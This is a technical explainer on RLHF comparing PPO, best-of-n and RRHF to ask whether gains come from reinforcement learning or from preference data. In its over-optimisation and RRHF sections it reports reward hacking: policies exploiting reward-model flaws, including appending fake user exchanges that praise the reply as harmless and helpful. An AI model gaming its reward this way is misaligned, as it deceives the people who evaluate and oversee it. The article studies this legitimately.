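# Does RLHF work because of reinforcement learning or because of human preference data?

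## What RLHF combines and how its parts can be separated

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers apply it after pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, as one of the steps that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model on those comparisons to score answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several simpler methods that use the same kind of comparisons without a reinforcement learning algorithm. Researchers disagree about how much of RLHF's benefit comes from the reinforcement learning and how much from the preference data.

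RLHF predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's choices between pairs of short video clips. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. The researchers kept collecting comparisons during training and found that this stopped the agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to OpenAI's GPT-3 on a broad range of written requests and named the result InstructGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats InstructGPT's three-stage recipe as canonical.

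### One prompt through the pipeline

Lambert illustrates differences in style with a request from a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. Answer A tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Answer B acknowledges the stress, then suggests doing one quick run-through, choosing one or two points for the audience to remember, and resting.

A model that has only been pretrained might write neither A nor B, because it continues text and could just as well extend the user's message or produce stray text from a web page. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example answers and the model trains to imitate them word by word. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage. The resulting model answers requests, and it could plausibly produce both A and B if a developer samples from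 it repeatedly on the presentation prompt. SFT gives it no way to rank the two, because the training data includes only answers to imitate and no examples of answers to avoid.

A labeller reads both answers and ranks them by picking one, say B. The prompt, the two answers and the choice together make a preference pair. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers at once, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. They did this for about 33,000 training prompts. The labels are noisy, as labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons.

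Developers then fit a reward model to the pairs. This is usually a language model with its word-predicting output layer replaced by one that gives a single number for a prompt and an answer. The link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the two answers, and r for the reward model's score. The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is then

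P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives B a score of 1.2 and A a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that a labeller will choose B about 73% of the time. Scores of 6.2 and 5.2 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores until the human-written example answers averaged 0.

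Training the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, with y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chooses B, as here. If the labeller had chosen A, it would have been 1.31, and training would have pushed the two scores towards each other. Minimising the average loss over many pairs produces a reward model that can score answers no labeller has seen, though with limited accuracy. When Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into groups, reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labellers in a held-out group 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with each other at close to the same rate, so much higher accuracy was probably not possible with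 this data.

The last stage needs prompts but no new labels. OpenAI's team used about 31,000 of them. For each prompt the policy, which is the language model in training regarded as a probability distribution over answers, generates an answer, and the reward model scores it. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

Here E is the average over prompts and over answers that the policy itself generates. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. The coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. For a single sampled answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). If training has made answer B twenty times as likely as it was under the SFT model, and β is 0.1, the penalty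 is about 0.3, which reduces B's score from 1.2 to about 0.9.

The reward model only approximates the labellers' judgments, so without a KL penalty a policy can learn strange answers that score highly but that no labeller would like. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit this over-optimisation. In their final models, they also mixed in training on pretraining text to recover performance lost on public language benchmarks.

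In OpenAI's evaluation, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4% of the time. That is a large gain over imitation alone, but it is weak evidence about which part of RLHF produced it, because the team had added the rankings, the reward model, the sampling of new answers and the reinforcement learning algorithm to the SFT model's training all at once.

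### What PPO does, and why it needs four models

The algorithm that OpenAI's team used for InstructGPT is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It belongs to the family of policy-gradient methods, which handle a simple difficulty: the reward model scores a finished answer, and that score does not indicate which other words would have been better. A policy-gradient method samples an answer, looks at how well it did, and shifts the model's parameters to make that answer more or less likely. In symbols, the update is proportional to

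A · ∇ log π(y|x),

where the gradient ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes answer y more probable, and A, the advantage, measures how much better the answer did than expected.

If every answer to an easy prompt scores between 2 and 3, an update without a comparison to the expected reward would make all of them more likely, including the weak ones, and noise would obscure the small differences between them. PPO deals with this by training a value model alongside the policy. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the value model predicts the reward still to come, and the advantage is the actual outcome minus that prediction. PPO makes a run of tokens more likely when it leads to a better answer than the value model had predicted.

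PPO also limits the size of each update. It reuses a batch of sampled answers for a few gradient steps, commonly one to four according to Lambert, and after the first of those steps the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy sampled it, and maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

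where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops gaining once it is 20% more likely than it was at sampling; a token with a negative advantage stops losing once it is 20% less likely. This clipping does a different job from the KL penalty. Clipping restrains the policy relative to its own recent version, and the KL penalty restrains it relative to the SFT model it started from.

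*Efficient RLHF* (2023) explains that PPO needs at least four models. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, and the reference model is a second copy that stays frozen. The reward model is also frozen, while the value model starts as a copy of it and continues training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training the policy and value model at the same time, both using the reward model's scores. *HetRL* (2025) divides one PPO step into six tasks: the policy generates answers, the reward, reference and value models each process them, and then the policy and value model are each updated.

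*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts 18 bytes of memory per parameter for a model in training and 2 for a frozen one. RLHF with two models in training (the policy and value models) and two frozen (the reward and reference models) therefore needs 40 bytes per parameter, or about 280 GB if each model has 7 billion parameters. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs with a classification loss and no separate reward model, needs one model in training and one frozen, or about 140 GB. This comparison assumes that all four RLHF models are the same size, which they need not be. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable, and they initialised the value model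 from it. On the survey's byte counts, the reward and value models would then have added only about 3% to the memory needed for the policy and reference models. Coordinating four models would still have been complex.

The value model is also a feature of PPO, not of policy gradients in general. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a later algorithm, drops it and instead compares each answer's score with the average score of several answers sampled for the same prompt.

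### Two meanings of "reinforcement learning"

RLHF lacks much of what makes reinforcement learning hard elsewhere. A robot's action changes its situation, and the consequences may arrive many steps later. In Ouyang and colleagues' set-up, by contrast, the policy answers a prompt, the reward model returns one number, and the episode ends. Lambert calls the implementation "very distinct from traditional RL". A simpler optimiser than PPO could therefore plausibly handle this reduced problem.

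Whether that would make reinforcement learning unnecessary depends on what the term means. Some people mean a policy-gradient optimiser, which uses advantage estimates and, in PPO's case, a value model and clipping. Others mean any process in which a model generates answers and learns from the scores they receive. This wider definition requires on-policy samples, which are answers from the current version of the model in training.

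A small variation on the presentation example shows how the narrow and wide meanings of "reinforcement learning" differ. Suppose a developer has the SFT model write ten answers to the prompt, scores them with the reward model, fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answer by ordinary imitation, and then repeats the cycle with the updated model. Lambert calls one round of this rejection sampling. The method uses no advantage, value model or clipping. If the repeated version performed as well as PPO, two people could agree about the experiment and still disagree about the role of reinforcement learning. Someone using the narrow meaning would conclude that it had been unnecessary, while someone using the wide meaning would conclude that it had produced the result.

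The general literature defines reinforcement learning even more broadly. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes the core objective as using noisy data samples to search for a policy that approximately maximises expected reward. The tutorial covers policy gradients as one approach among several, and includes offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed body of past data. By this definition, even DPO on a fixed set of pairs is arguably reinforcement learning, since it aims at the same KL-penalised objective as PPO. So broad a definition leaves almost nothing to dispute, so the more useful distinction is between the narrow meaning and the on-policy one.

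The two meanings of "reinforcement learning" are easy to confuse. Lambert uses the narrow meaning when he asks whether aligning a language model requires the inner workings of reinforcement learning, "with value functions, policy gradients, and all". The heading above his discussion uses the other meaning, which is about online and offline data.

Offline training uses a fixed set of answers, while online training keeps generating new answers from the current policy and scoring them. The distinction applies separately to the policy and the human labels, so a system can be online in one respect and largely offline in the other. For example, PPO trained InstructGPT on new answers that it generated throughout training, but the human comparisons used to train the reward model were mostly of answers from earlier supervised models, with only some from PPO models. As the policy moved away from the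 SFT model, the reward model increasingly scored kinds of answers that labellers had seldom judged. Christiano and colleagues had avoided this by having people judge new behaviour throughout training.

### Four ingredients

RLHF with PPO has four parts that a researcher can try to remove or replace. The preference labels supply all its information about what people prefer, since the PPO stage adds prompts but no human judgements. The separate reward model is trained on those labels to score answers that nobody has compared. On-policy sampling determines which answers are scored, and the optimiser determines how the scores change the policy.

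Other methods use only some of these parts. Best-of-n generates n answers, returns the one with the highest reward and leaves the model unchanged. RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback) trains a model to give higher probability to better-ranked answers. DPO can train offline on a fixed set of pairs, or online on new pairs that the current policy generates and a reward model or another judge labels.

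| Method | Preference labels | Separate reward model | On-policy samples | What changes the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No | No | No | Imitation of example answers |
| Best-of-n | Yes, through the reward model | Yes | Yes, at the time of answering | Nothing |
| RRHF | Yes, through the ranking | Usually, to rank answers | Partly: the basic version samples before training | Ranking loss, plus imitation of the best answer |
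| Offline DPO | Yes | No | No | Classification loss on pairs |
| Online DPO | Yes | Usually, to label new pairs | Yes | Classification loss on pairs |
| PPO | Yes, through the reward model | Yes | Yes | Policy gradient |

Some table entries are less clear-cut than they look. If the pairs for offline DPO came from the SFT model, they are on-policy at the first update and become off-policy as the model changes. On-policy sampling also can't be added by itself, because a new answer is useless for this kind of training until something has judged it. A method that adds new samples therefore normally adds a reward model or a judge as well.

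PPO uses a reward model, on-policy samples and a policy gradient, and offline DPO uses none of them, so if PPO outperforms offline DPO, any of the three could be the reason. Comparing online DPO with PPO tests the optimiser more directly, provided the same reward model labels the pairs for DPO and scores the answers for PPO. Comparing offline with online DPO comes close to isolating the effect of on-policy samples, but a judge better informed than the original labellers would also add new information.

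Researchers can also drop the preference labels and keep the sampling and the policy gradient. This requires a checkable reward, meaning an automatic test of correctness, such as comparing the model's answer with the known answer to a mathematics problem. No such test exists for the panicking user's request, so training for it can use only people's preferences or another model's imitation of them.

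## OpenAI's early experiments: choosing the best sample against training with PPO

Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI used human comparisons and PPO to train models for three kinds of writing, namely summaries, long answers researched on the web, and replies to general requests. In each case, people preferred the PPO model's writing to the writing of the supervised model it started from. For the first two, the researchers also tried best-of-n, which uses the reward model but no reinforcement learning. A fourth project compared best-of-n and PPO in a simulation, where the researchers could measure quality as often as they liked.

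### Supervised models against PPO models

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They first trained a supervised model to imitate the short summaries that people had written of their own posts, taken from a filtered set of about 123,000. They then collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries, fitted a reward model to them and trained the policy with PPO.

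Labellers compared each model's summaries with the ones the posts' authors had written. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The PPO models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post, and length explained about a third of the gap between the PPO and supervised models at 6.7 billion parameters. After an adjustment for length, labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

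The team's quality ratings also suggest why the supervised model did badly. Labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7, and gave the top mark to 23% of the summaries written by Reddit users, 20% of those from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model and 45% of those from the PPO model. The supervised model had come close to the quality of the examples it imitated, so imitating them further probably could not have improved it much.

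That makes the comparison a poor test of reinforcement learning. The supervised model learned from whatever Reddit users wrote. The PPO model also learned from thousands of hours of work by labellers trained to apply the researchers' criteria, and labellers with the same training judged the results. A fairer baseline would have been a model fine-tuned on good example summaries that took the same number of hours to write. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they could not afford it. Their result therefore doesn't show whether collecting comparisons is better than writing examples for the same number of hours, or whether PPO was a good way to use the comparisons.

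InstructGPT avoided part of this problem. The roughly 40 contractors who ranked answers for Ouyang and colleagues also wrote the examples for the SFT model, so both models learned from people with the same instructions. This makes the 73.4% preference for InstructGPT over the SFT model more informative. But only the PPO model was trained on the rankings, so it still had extra data.

The SFT model had also gained a little from the rankings. Its predictions of held-out examples began to worsen after one pass over the training examples, but Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 passes because the extra training raised both its reward-model score and its human ratings. They then used the reward model to select the final version, which is selection by human preference without reinforcement learning, applied to whole models instead of single answers. The 73.4% therefore understates the gap between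 a model with no preference data and one with all of it, though by an unknown amount.

Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that PPO was essential. For future work, they suggested alternatives such as expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own best outputs, and training the model to imitate some of the answers in the comparison data. An experiment to test whether PPO matters must use the same comparisons and the same reward model for PPO and the alternative. The simplest alternative to test is best-of-n.

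### How best-of-n works

If n is 4, the SFT model writes four answers to the user who is panicking about a presentation, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. All of the improvement comes from using the reward model's scores to choose among answers the SFT model already produces.

The procedure as a whole still has a definite probability of returning any given answer, so it counts as a policy, and one can ask how far it lies from the SFT model. OpenAI's researchers used the formula

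KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms, so that the unit is the nat.

The formula follows from how the answers rank. Let u be the probability that a fresh answer from the SFT model scores lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An answer at rank u wins among n samples if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1), and any of the n samples could be the winner. Selection therefore multiplies an answer's probability by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over winning answers, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the highest of n uniform draws, the average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

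For n = 4, the KL divergence from the SFT model is 1.386 − 0.750, or about 0.64 nats. For n = 64, it is 4.159 − 0.984, or about 3.17 nats, so sixteen times as many samples increase the divergence only about fivefold. On average, the reward model ranks the best of 4 samples above 80% of what the SFT model would write, and the best of 64 above 98.5%. Because the factor n·u^(n−1) is at most n, best-of-64 can make an answer at most 64 times as likely as it was, and an answer that the SFT model would practically never write remains very unlikely.

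The derivation assumes that two samples never tie, which is nearly true if each possible answer is improbable. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is in general an upper bound on the divergence. If an SFT model always gave the same reply to a prompt, best-of-64 would return that reply too, and the true divergence would be 0 instead of the formula's 3.17. The error is probably small for answers of a paragraph or more.

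### Equal reward models, different optimisers

Stiennon and colleagues could raise the average reward of their summaries by increasing n in best-of-n sampling or by weakening the KL penalty in PPO. They report that when a best-of-n policy and a PPO policy had the same average reward, labellers judged them to be of similar quality. This is the closest the early work comes to a direct answer, but it deserves limited weight because it is reported in one sentence of an appendix, without figures.

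The PPO policies had also moved much further from the supervised model. With the same supervised model and reward model, the team's best-of-512 policy was 5.2 nats away and its least restrained PPO policy was 19 nats away. By the formula, best-of-n would need almost 500 million samples per post to move that far. If labellers saw no difference at equal reward, much of PPO's movement changed the summaries without making them better or worse.

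Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods quantitatively in *WebGPT*. They trained GPT-3 to answer questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model could search the web, follow links and quote passages before writing an answer with references. They first trained it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between answers, used about 16,000 to train reward models and kept the rest for evaluation.

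The team tried both PPO and best-of-64 on the same 175-billion-parameter imitation model. Labellers preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's single answers 68% of the time, and they preferred the PPO model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, those are score advantages of about 0.75 and 0.32, so choosing among samples improved the score more than twice as much as PPO did. Choosing the best of many answers from the PPO model was little better than using best-of-n with the imitation model. The team left reinforcement learning out of its main system, whose answers labellers preferred to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

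WebGPT is good evidence that preference data can produce a large gain without a policy gradient. It is weaker evidence that PPO is the worse optimiser, because best-of-64 had 64 attempts at each question and the PPO model had one. Nakano and colleagues point out that extra attempts help especially with browsing, because the model can visit many more websites and the reward model can score the attempts afterwards. They add that PPO, unlike best-of-n, needs its training settings tuned. Most of the answers used to train the reward model also came from imitation and best-of-n models, so its scores may have been less reliable for PPO's answers.

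The reason PPO added so little to best-of-n is less certain. The team suggests that both methods may exploit the same reward model and run into the same errors in it. PPO may also make a model's answers less varied, they suggest, which leaves best-of-n with less to choose from.

Best-of-64 also takes 64 times as much computation to answer every question. PPO requires a large training run, about 320 GPU-days for Stiennon and colleagues' larger summariser, but the trained model then needs only one attempt per request. Nakano and colleagues found some benefit from PPO when less computing power was available for each answer. On this view, PPO's contribution is to build the reward model's choices into the policy's parameters, and other methods, such as RRHF, might do that without a policy gradient.

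Any comparison of a supervised model with a PPO model depends on how well the supervised model is tuned. *WebGPT* reports that the team used human evaluations and reward-model scores to tune the imitation model's training length and its sampling temperature, which controls how random its answers are. This alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning. If the team had published the earlier comparison, readers would have credited PPO with an improvement that better settings for the imitation model could produce.

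### Over-optimisation

Raising the reward model's score improves answers at first. Past some point, the score keeps rising mainly because the policy produces answers that the reward model overrates, and real quality falls. The KL penalty is meant to limit this problem, called over-optimisation.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of PPO policies against an early version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to judge the summaries. The summaries improved under light optimisation but got worse as optimisation increased, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices. The team also found that their reward models favoured longer summaries, which was a likely source of error. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model chose the shorter version less often than human judges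 did.

Mapping this decline in detail would take a very large number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the humans with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with PPO, without giving either method access to the gold scores. They recorded how the gold score changed as the policy moved away from its starting point.

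With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score R followed two different curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

In both formulas, α sets the initial gain and β sets the rate at which over-optimisation reduces it. The researchers fitted the two coefficients separately for each method. Further optimisation starts to do harm where the slope of the curve is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. For example, with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, a best-of-n curve peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats and returns to its starting level at 25 nats.

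Both formulas were fitted to data rather than derived from theory, and the second cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

At equal KL divergence, best-of-n looks more efficient than PPO, which needed much more KL to reach a given improvement and also more before over-optimisation set in. Gao and colleagues warn against ranking the methods this way because KL divergence measures every change in a policy's behaviour, including changes that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score. It also grows roughly with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the number of training steps in PPO without a KL penalty. PPO's grows this way because each step starts from the policy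 the previous step produced.

The researchers also compared the methods at equal proxy score, which both try to raise, and the two curves were much more alike. PPO began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n. This is the best evidence in OpenAI's early work that PPO can gain something from a reward model that choosing among samples cannot. A developer could get that advantage only by stopping training near the peak, which is hard to locate without a gold model. The researchers mostly used default PPO settings, and other settings might give different curves.

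The KL penalty mattered less than its place in the RLHF objective suggests. Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without it. When they varied it, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the initial policy but did not measurably raise the gold score, so its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training earlier. They caution that this result could be sensitive to training settings.

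Gao and colleagues also tested the contribution of the preference data. With a proxy of fixed size, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation under both methods. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Going over the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. The benefit therefore came from the extra information in the labels rather than from extra training of the reward model. The researchers found no simple formula for this effect, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still lists an explicit law for preference dataset size as missing from their work.

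Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall in gold scores. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting answers for a high proxy score then favours quality and lucky noise equally, so each extra point of proxy score adds, on average, half a point of gold score. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it doesn't fall. Since the measured gold scores did fall, either the noise must behave differently from this simple model or the proxies must have more systematic faults, such as favouring long answers, that optimisation amplifies. The policy's size made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between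 proxy and gold scores.

The simulation is limited because its gold model is also a reward model with the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, and its labels have none of the disagreement found in human labels. The gold model may make some of the same errors as the proxies. If so, real over-optimisation would be worse than the gold scores indicate. This problem affects the comparison between best-of-n and PPO less, since both methods used the same proxies and gold model.

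Over-optimisation also occurs without reinforcement learning, so dropping PPO does not remove the risk of optimising too hard against a limited set of preferences. Gao and colleagues observed it with best-of-n, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO-type methods, which train no separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's preferences in place of gold scores. The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted the resulting win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but their best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well.

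## RRHF: replacing the policy gradient with a ranking loss

Training a model to produce the answers a reward model scores highest avoids the repeated sampling of best-of-n. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained models this way in *RRHF*, using a loss that compares pairs of answers instead of a policy gradient. They reported that the method performed about as well as PPO on dialogue data.

### How the loss works

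RRHF starts with several answers to each prompt. They can come from the model itself, from another model such as ChatGPT, from people or from an existing dataset. A reward model or a person then ranks them. The model in training also scores each answer, using the average log probability of its tokens:

p_i = (1/|y_i|) · Σ_t log π(y_i,t | x, y_i,<t).

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in answer i, and each term in the sum is the log probability the model gives token t after the prompt and the earlier tokens. Every additional token lowers the sum, so without the division by length, long answers would score low merely for being long.

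The ranking loss compares these scores with the rewards r:

L_rank = Σ max(0, p_i − p_j), over all pairs with r_i < r_j.

A pair of answers adds nothing to the loss if the answer with the higher reward already has the higher score. If the order is wrong, the pair adds the difference between the two scores.

Suppose a developer collects three answers for the user who is panicking about a presentation. Answer B acknowledges the stress and has a reward of 2, answer A does not and has a reward of 1, and answer C contains only a good-luck wish and has a reward of 0. The model's scores for B, A and C are −1.2, −0.9 and −1.5, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 30%, 41% and 22%. The model scores both B and A above C, so those pairs add nothing to the loss. But it scores A above B, so the total ranking loss is −0.9 − (−1.2) = 0.3. Training on this loss raises B's score and lowers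 A's until they are equal.

Only the order of the rewards affects this calculation. The loss would still be 0.3 if B's reward were 20, whereas PPO's updates depend on the size of the reward. RRHF also needs no value model, because it judges each answer against other answers to the same prompt.

RRHF adds a second loss, the ordinary SFT loss on the highest-reward answer. In the example, this loss is 1.2 per token of B, and it keeps raising B's probability after the ranking loss reaches zero. Yuan and colleagues added the two losses with equal weight. In their preliminary experiments, giving the ranking loss 10 or 100 times as much weight made results worse. With only one answer per prompt, there are no pairs to rank, and RRHF reduces to SFT.

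### Memory, settings and training time

RRHF needs only one model in memory during training because the reward model can score every answer beforehand. It needs two if the reward model has to score new answers along the way, while PPO needs four. The basic form of RRHF has no KL penalty and so needs no reference model. Yuan and colleagues argue that the penalty serves no purpose when the model generates its samples before training instead of during it. RRHF loses part of its memory saving because it processes several answers to a prompt together.

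RRHF adds about 30 lines to standard SFT code and trains well with SFT's settings. A developer using PPO must also choose a clipping range, a KL coefficient and settings for estimating advantages. With RRHF, the main additional choices are how many answers to collect and how to sample them.

In basic RRHF, sampling the answers before training took four to six hours for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight A100 GPUs, and training took another four to six. A version that generated new answers throughout training took about 30 hours. Both versions replaced the policy gradient with the same ranking loss, so much of the basic version's speed comes from sampling in advance.

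### Results on dialogue data

Yuan and colleagues ran their main experiments on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains conversations with two candidate replies each and a label for the preferred one. They started from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. For each prompt, they sampled four replies from Alpaca and added the two from the dataset. A public reward model trained on the same dataset supplied the rewards for both RRHF and PPO, and also scored the finished models.

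| Replies | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Dataset's rejected replies | −1.48 |
| Dataset's preferred replies | −1.24 |
| Alpaca without further training | −1.18 |
| Alpaca with PPO | −1.03 |
| Alpaca with RRHF, diverse beam search | −1.03 |
| Best-of-4 from Alpaca | −0.97 |
| Alpaca with RRHF, top-p sampling | −0.96 |

Diverse beam search looks for several probable answers that differ from one another, while top-p sampling draws tokens at random according to their probability. The score for RRHF with diverse beam search is an average of three runs, which ranged from −1.05 to −1.01. The gain of 0.15 over untrained Alpaca is more than half the 0.24 gap between the reward model's scores for the dataset's preferred and rejected replies.

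With top-p sampling, a single answer from RRHF scored as well as the best of four from Alpaca. RRHF had trained the policy to produce the kind of answers the reward model scores highly, which is also what PPO seemed to contribute in OpenAI's early experiments. In 100 comparisons between RRHF and PPO, human annotators preferred RRHF's reply 27 times and PPO's 25 times, and called the other 48 ties.

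But the two methods had changed the model in different ways. The RRHF model gave the dataset's preferred reply a higher average log probability than the rejected one in 61.75% of pairs, compared with 45.13% for Alpaca before either method was applied and 46.03% for the PPO model. PPO had raised the reward of the model's own replies while barely changing how it ranked the dataset's replies. The reward model itself ranked 68.49% of the pairs correctly.

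The team tested whether the ranking loss was necessary by removing it and keeping only the imitation of the best answer. With ordinary beam search, the mean reward fell from −1.03 to −1.14. Most of the 0.15 gain had therefore come from comparing better answers with worse ones. Imitation alone achieved only 0.04 of it, which is no larger than the spread between the three runs with diverse beam search.

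### Where the training answers come from

The choice of answers made a larger difference than the choice between RRHF and PPO. Yuan and colleagues kept the loss the same and varied the answers that Alpaca learned from:

| Answers for each training prompt | Mean reward of the best training answer | Mean reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's two replies | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Four from Alpaca | −1.02 | −1.08 |
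| Four from Alpaca and the dataset's two | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| The same, second round | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| The same, third round | −0.65 | −0.94 |
| New answers throughout training | Not reported | 0.34 |
| New answers throughout, with a KL penalty | Not reported | −0.86 |

When trained on the dataset's pairs alone, Alpaca ended with a reward score of −1.31, down from −1.18 before RRHF training. LLaMA also ended at −1.31, as did a version of Alpaca fine-tuned on the dataset's preferred replies. The reward model rated those replies slightly below Alpaca's own answers, so imitating them probably lowered Alpaca's score. Adding four of Alpaca's own answers to each pair raised the score above its starting point.

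In the first three rows, the trained model's reward is close to that of the best answer in its training set. Yuan and colleagues concluded that RRHF learns to reproduce best-of-n. If so, RRHF can improve well beyond its starting model only if it has better answers to learn from. The later rounds provide these by sampling from the improved model. Human annotators preferred the second-round model to the first-round model in 10 of 100 comparisons and called the other 90 ties.

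The last two columns match less closely in later rounds, partly because some models had learned to exploit the reward model by following their reply with an invented exchange in which the user confirms that the reply was harmless and helpful. The reward model gave these responses high scores. The researchers removed the invented text before scoring the trained models, and found that when they left it in, the scores stayed close to the training maximum.

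Generating new answers throughout training made the problem much worse. Every 32 training steps, the team updated the model that supplied the samples. The mean reward soon reached 0.34, far above any other version, but the replies were friendly and meaningless, mostly thanks and offers of more help. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 restored sensible text and gave a reward of −0.86, better than PPO or basic RRHF. But this version required tuning the KL coefficient and running a reward model and a reference model during training, which Yuan and colleagues had set out to avoid.

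Over-optimisation occurred without a policy gradient, as it did with best-of-n. So some of the complexity usually attributed to PPO, including the KL penalty and the extra model it requires, seems to come from repeatedly sampling against an imperfect reward model.

RRHF tests the need for "reinforcement learning" only in the narrow sense, because it drops the policy gradient but keeps a reward model and, in its successful versions, answers from the model itself. If RRHF really performs as well as PPO, policy gradients are unnecessary for this task, but on-policy sampling may still matter. Replacing the dataset's pairs with a mixture that included Alpaca's answers raised the reward by 0.29, almost twice PPO's entire gain.

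That increase doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy samples, because Alpaca's answers were also better than the dataset's. LLaMA had no instruction tuning, and its own replies averaged only −1.89. Training on the dataset's pairs alone gave −1.31, while adding LLaMA's replies gave −1.34 with diverse beam search and −1.27 with ordinary beam search. On-policy samples were of little use when they were poor, so the quality of the answers probably explains much of Alpaca's improvement.

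### Problems with the comparison to PPO

The claim that RRHF matches PPO rests on a weak PPO baseline. Yuan and colleagues took their PPO settings from a public software library, where they had been chosen for a different 6-billion-parameter model. They tried many ways of sampling answers for RRHF but describe no comparable search over PPO settings. They criticize PPO for depending heavily on its settings, and if so, the borrowed settings may have made it perform much worse.

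The scoring is also a problem because the study evaluated both methods with the same reward model it used to train them. The scores measure how well each method raised the proxy reward, and are weaker evidence of which one people would prefer. For example, the online version of RRHF got the highest reward in the study, but its replies were useless.

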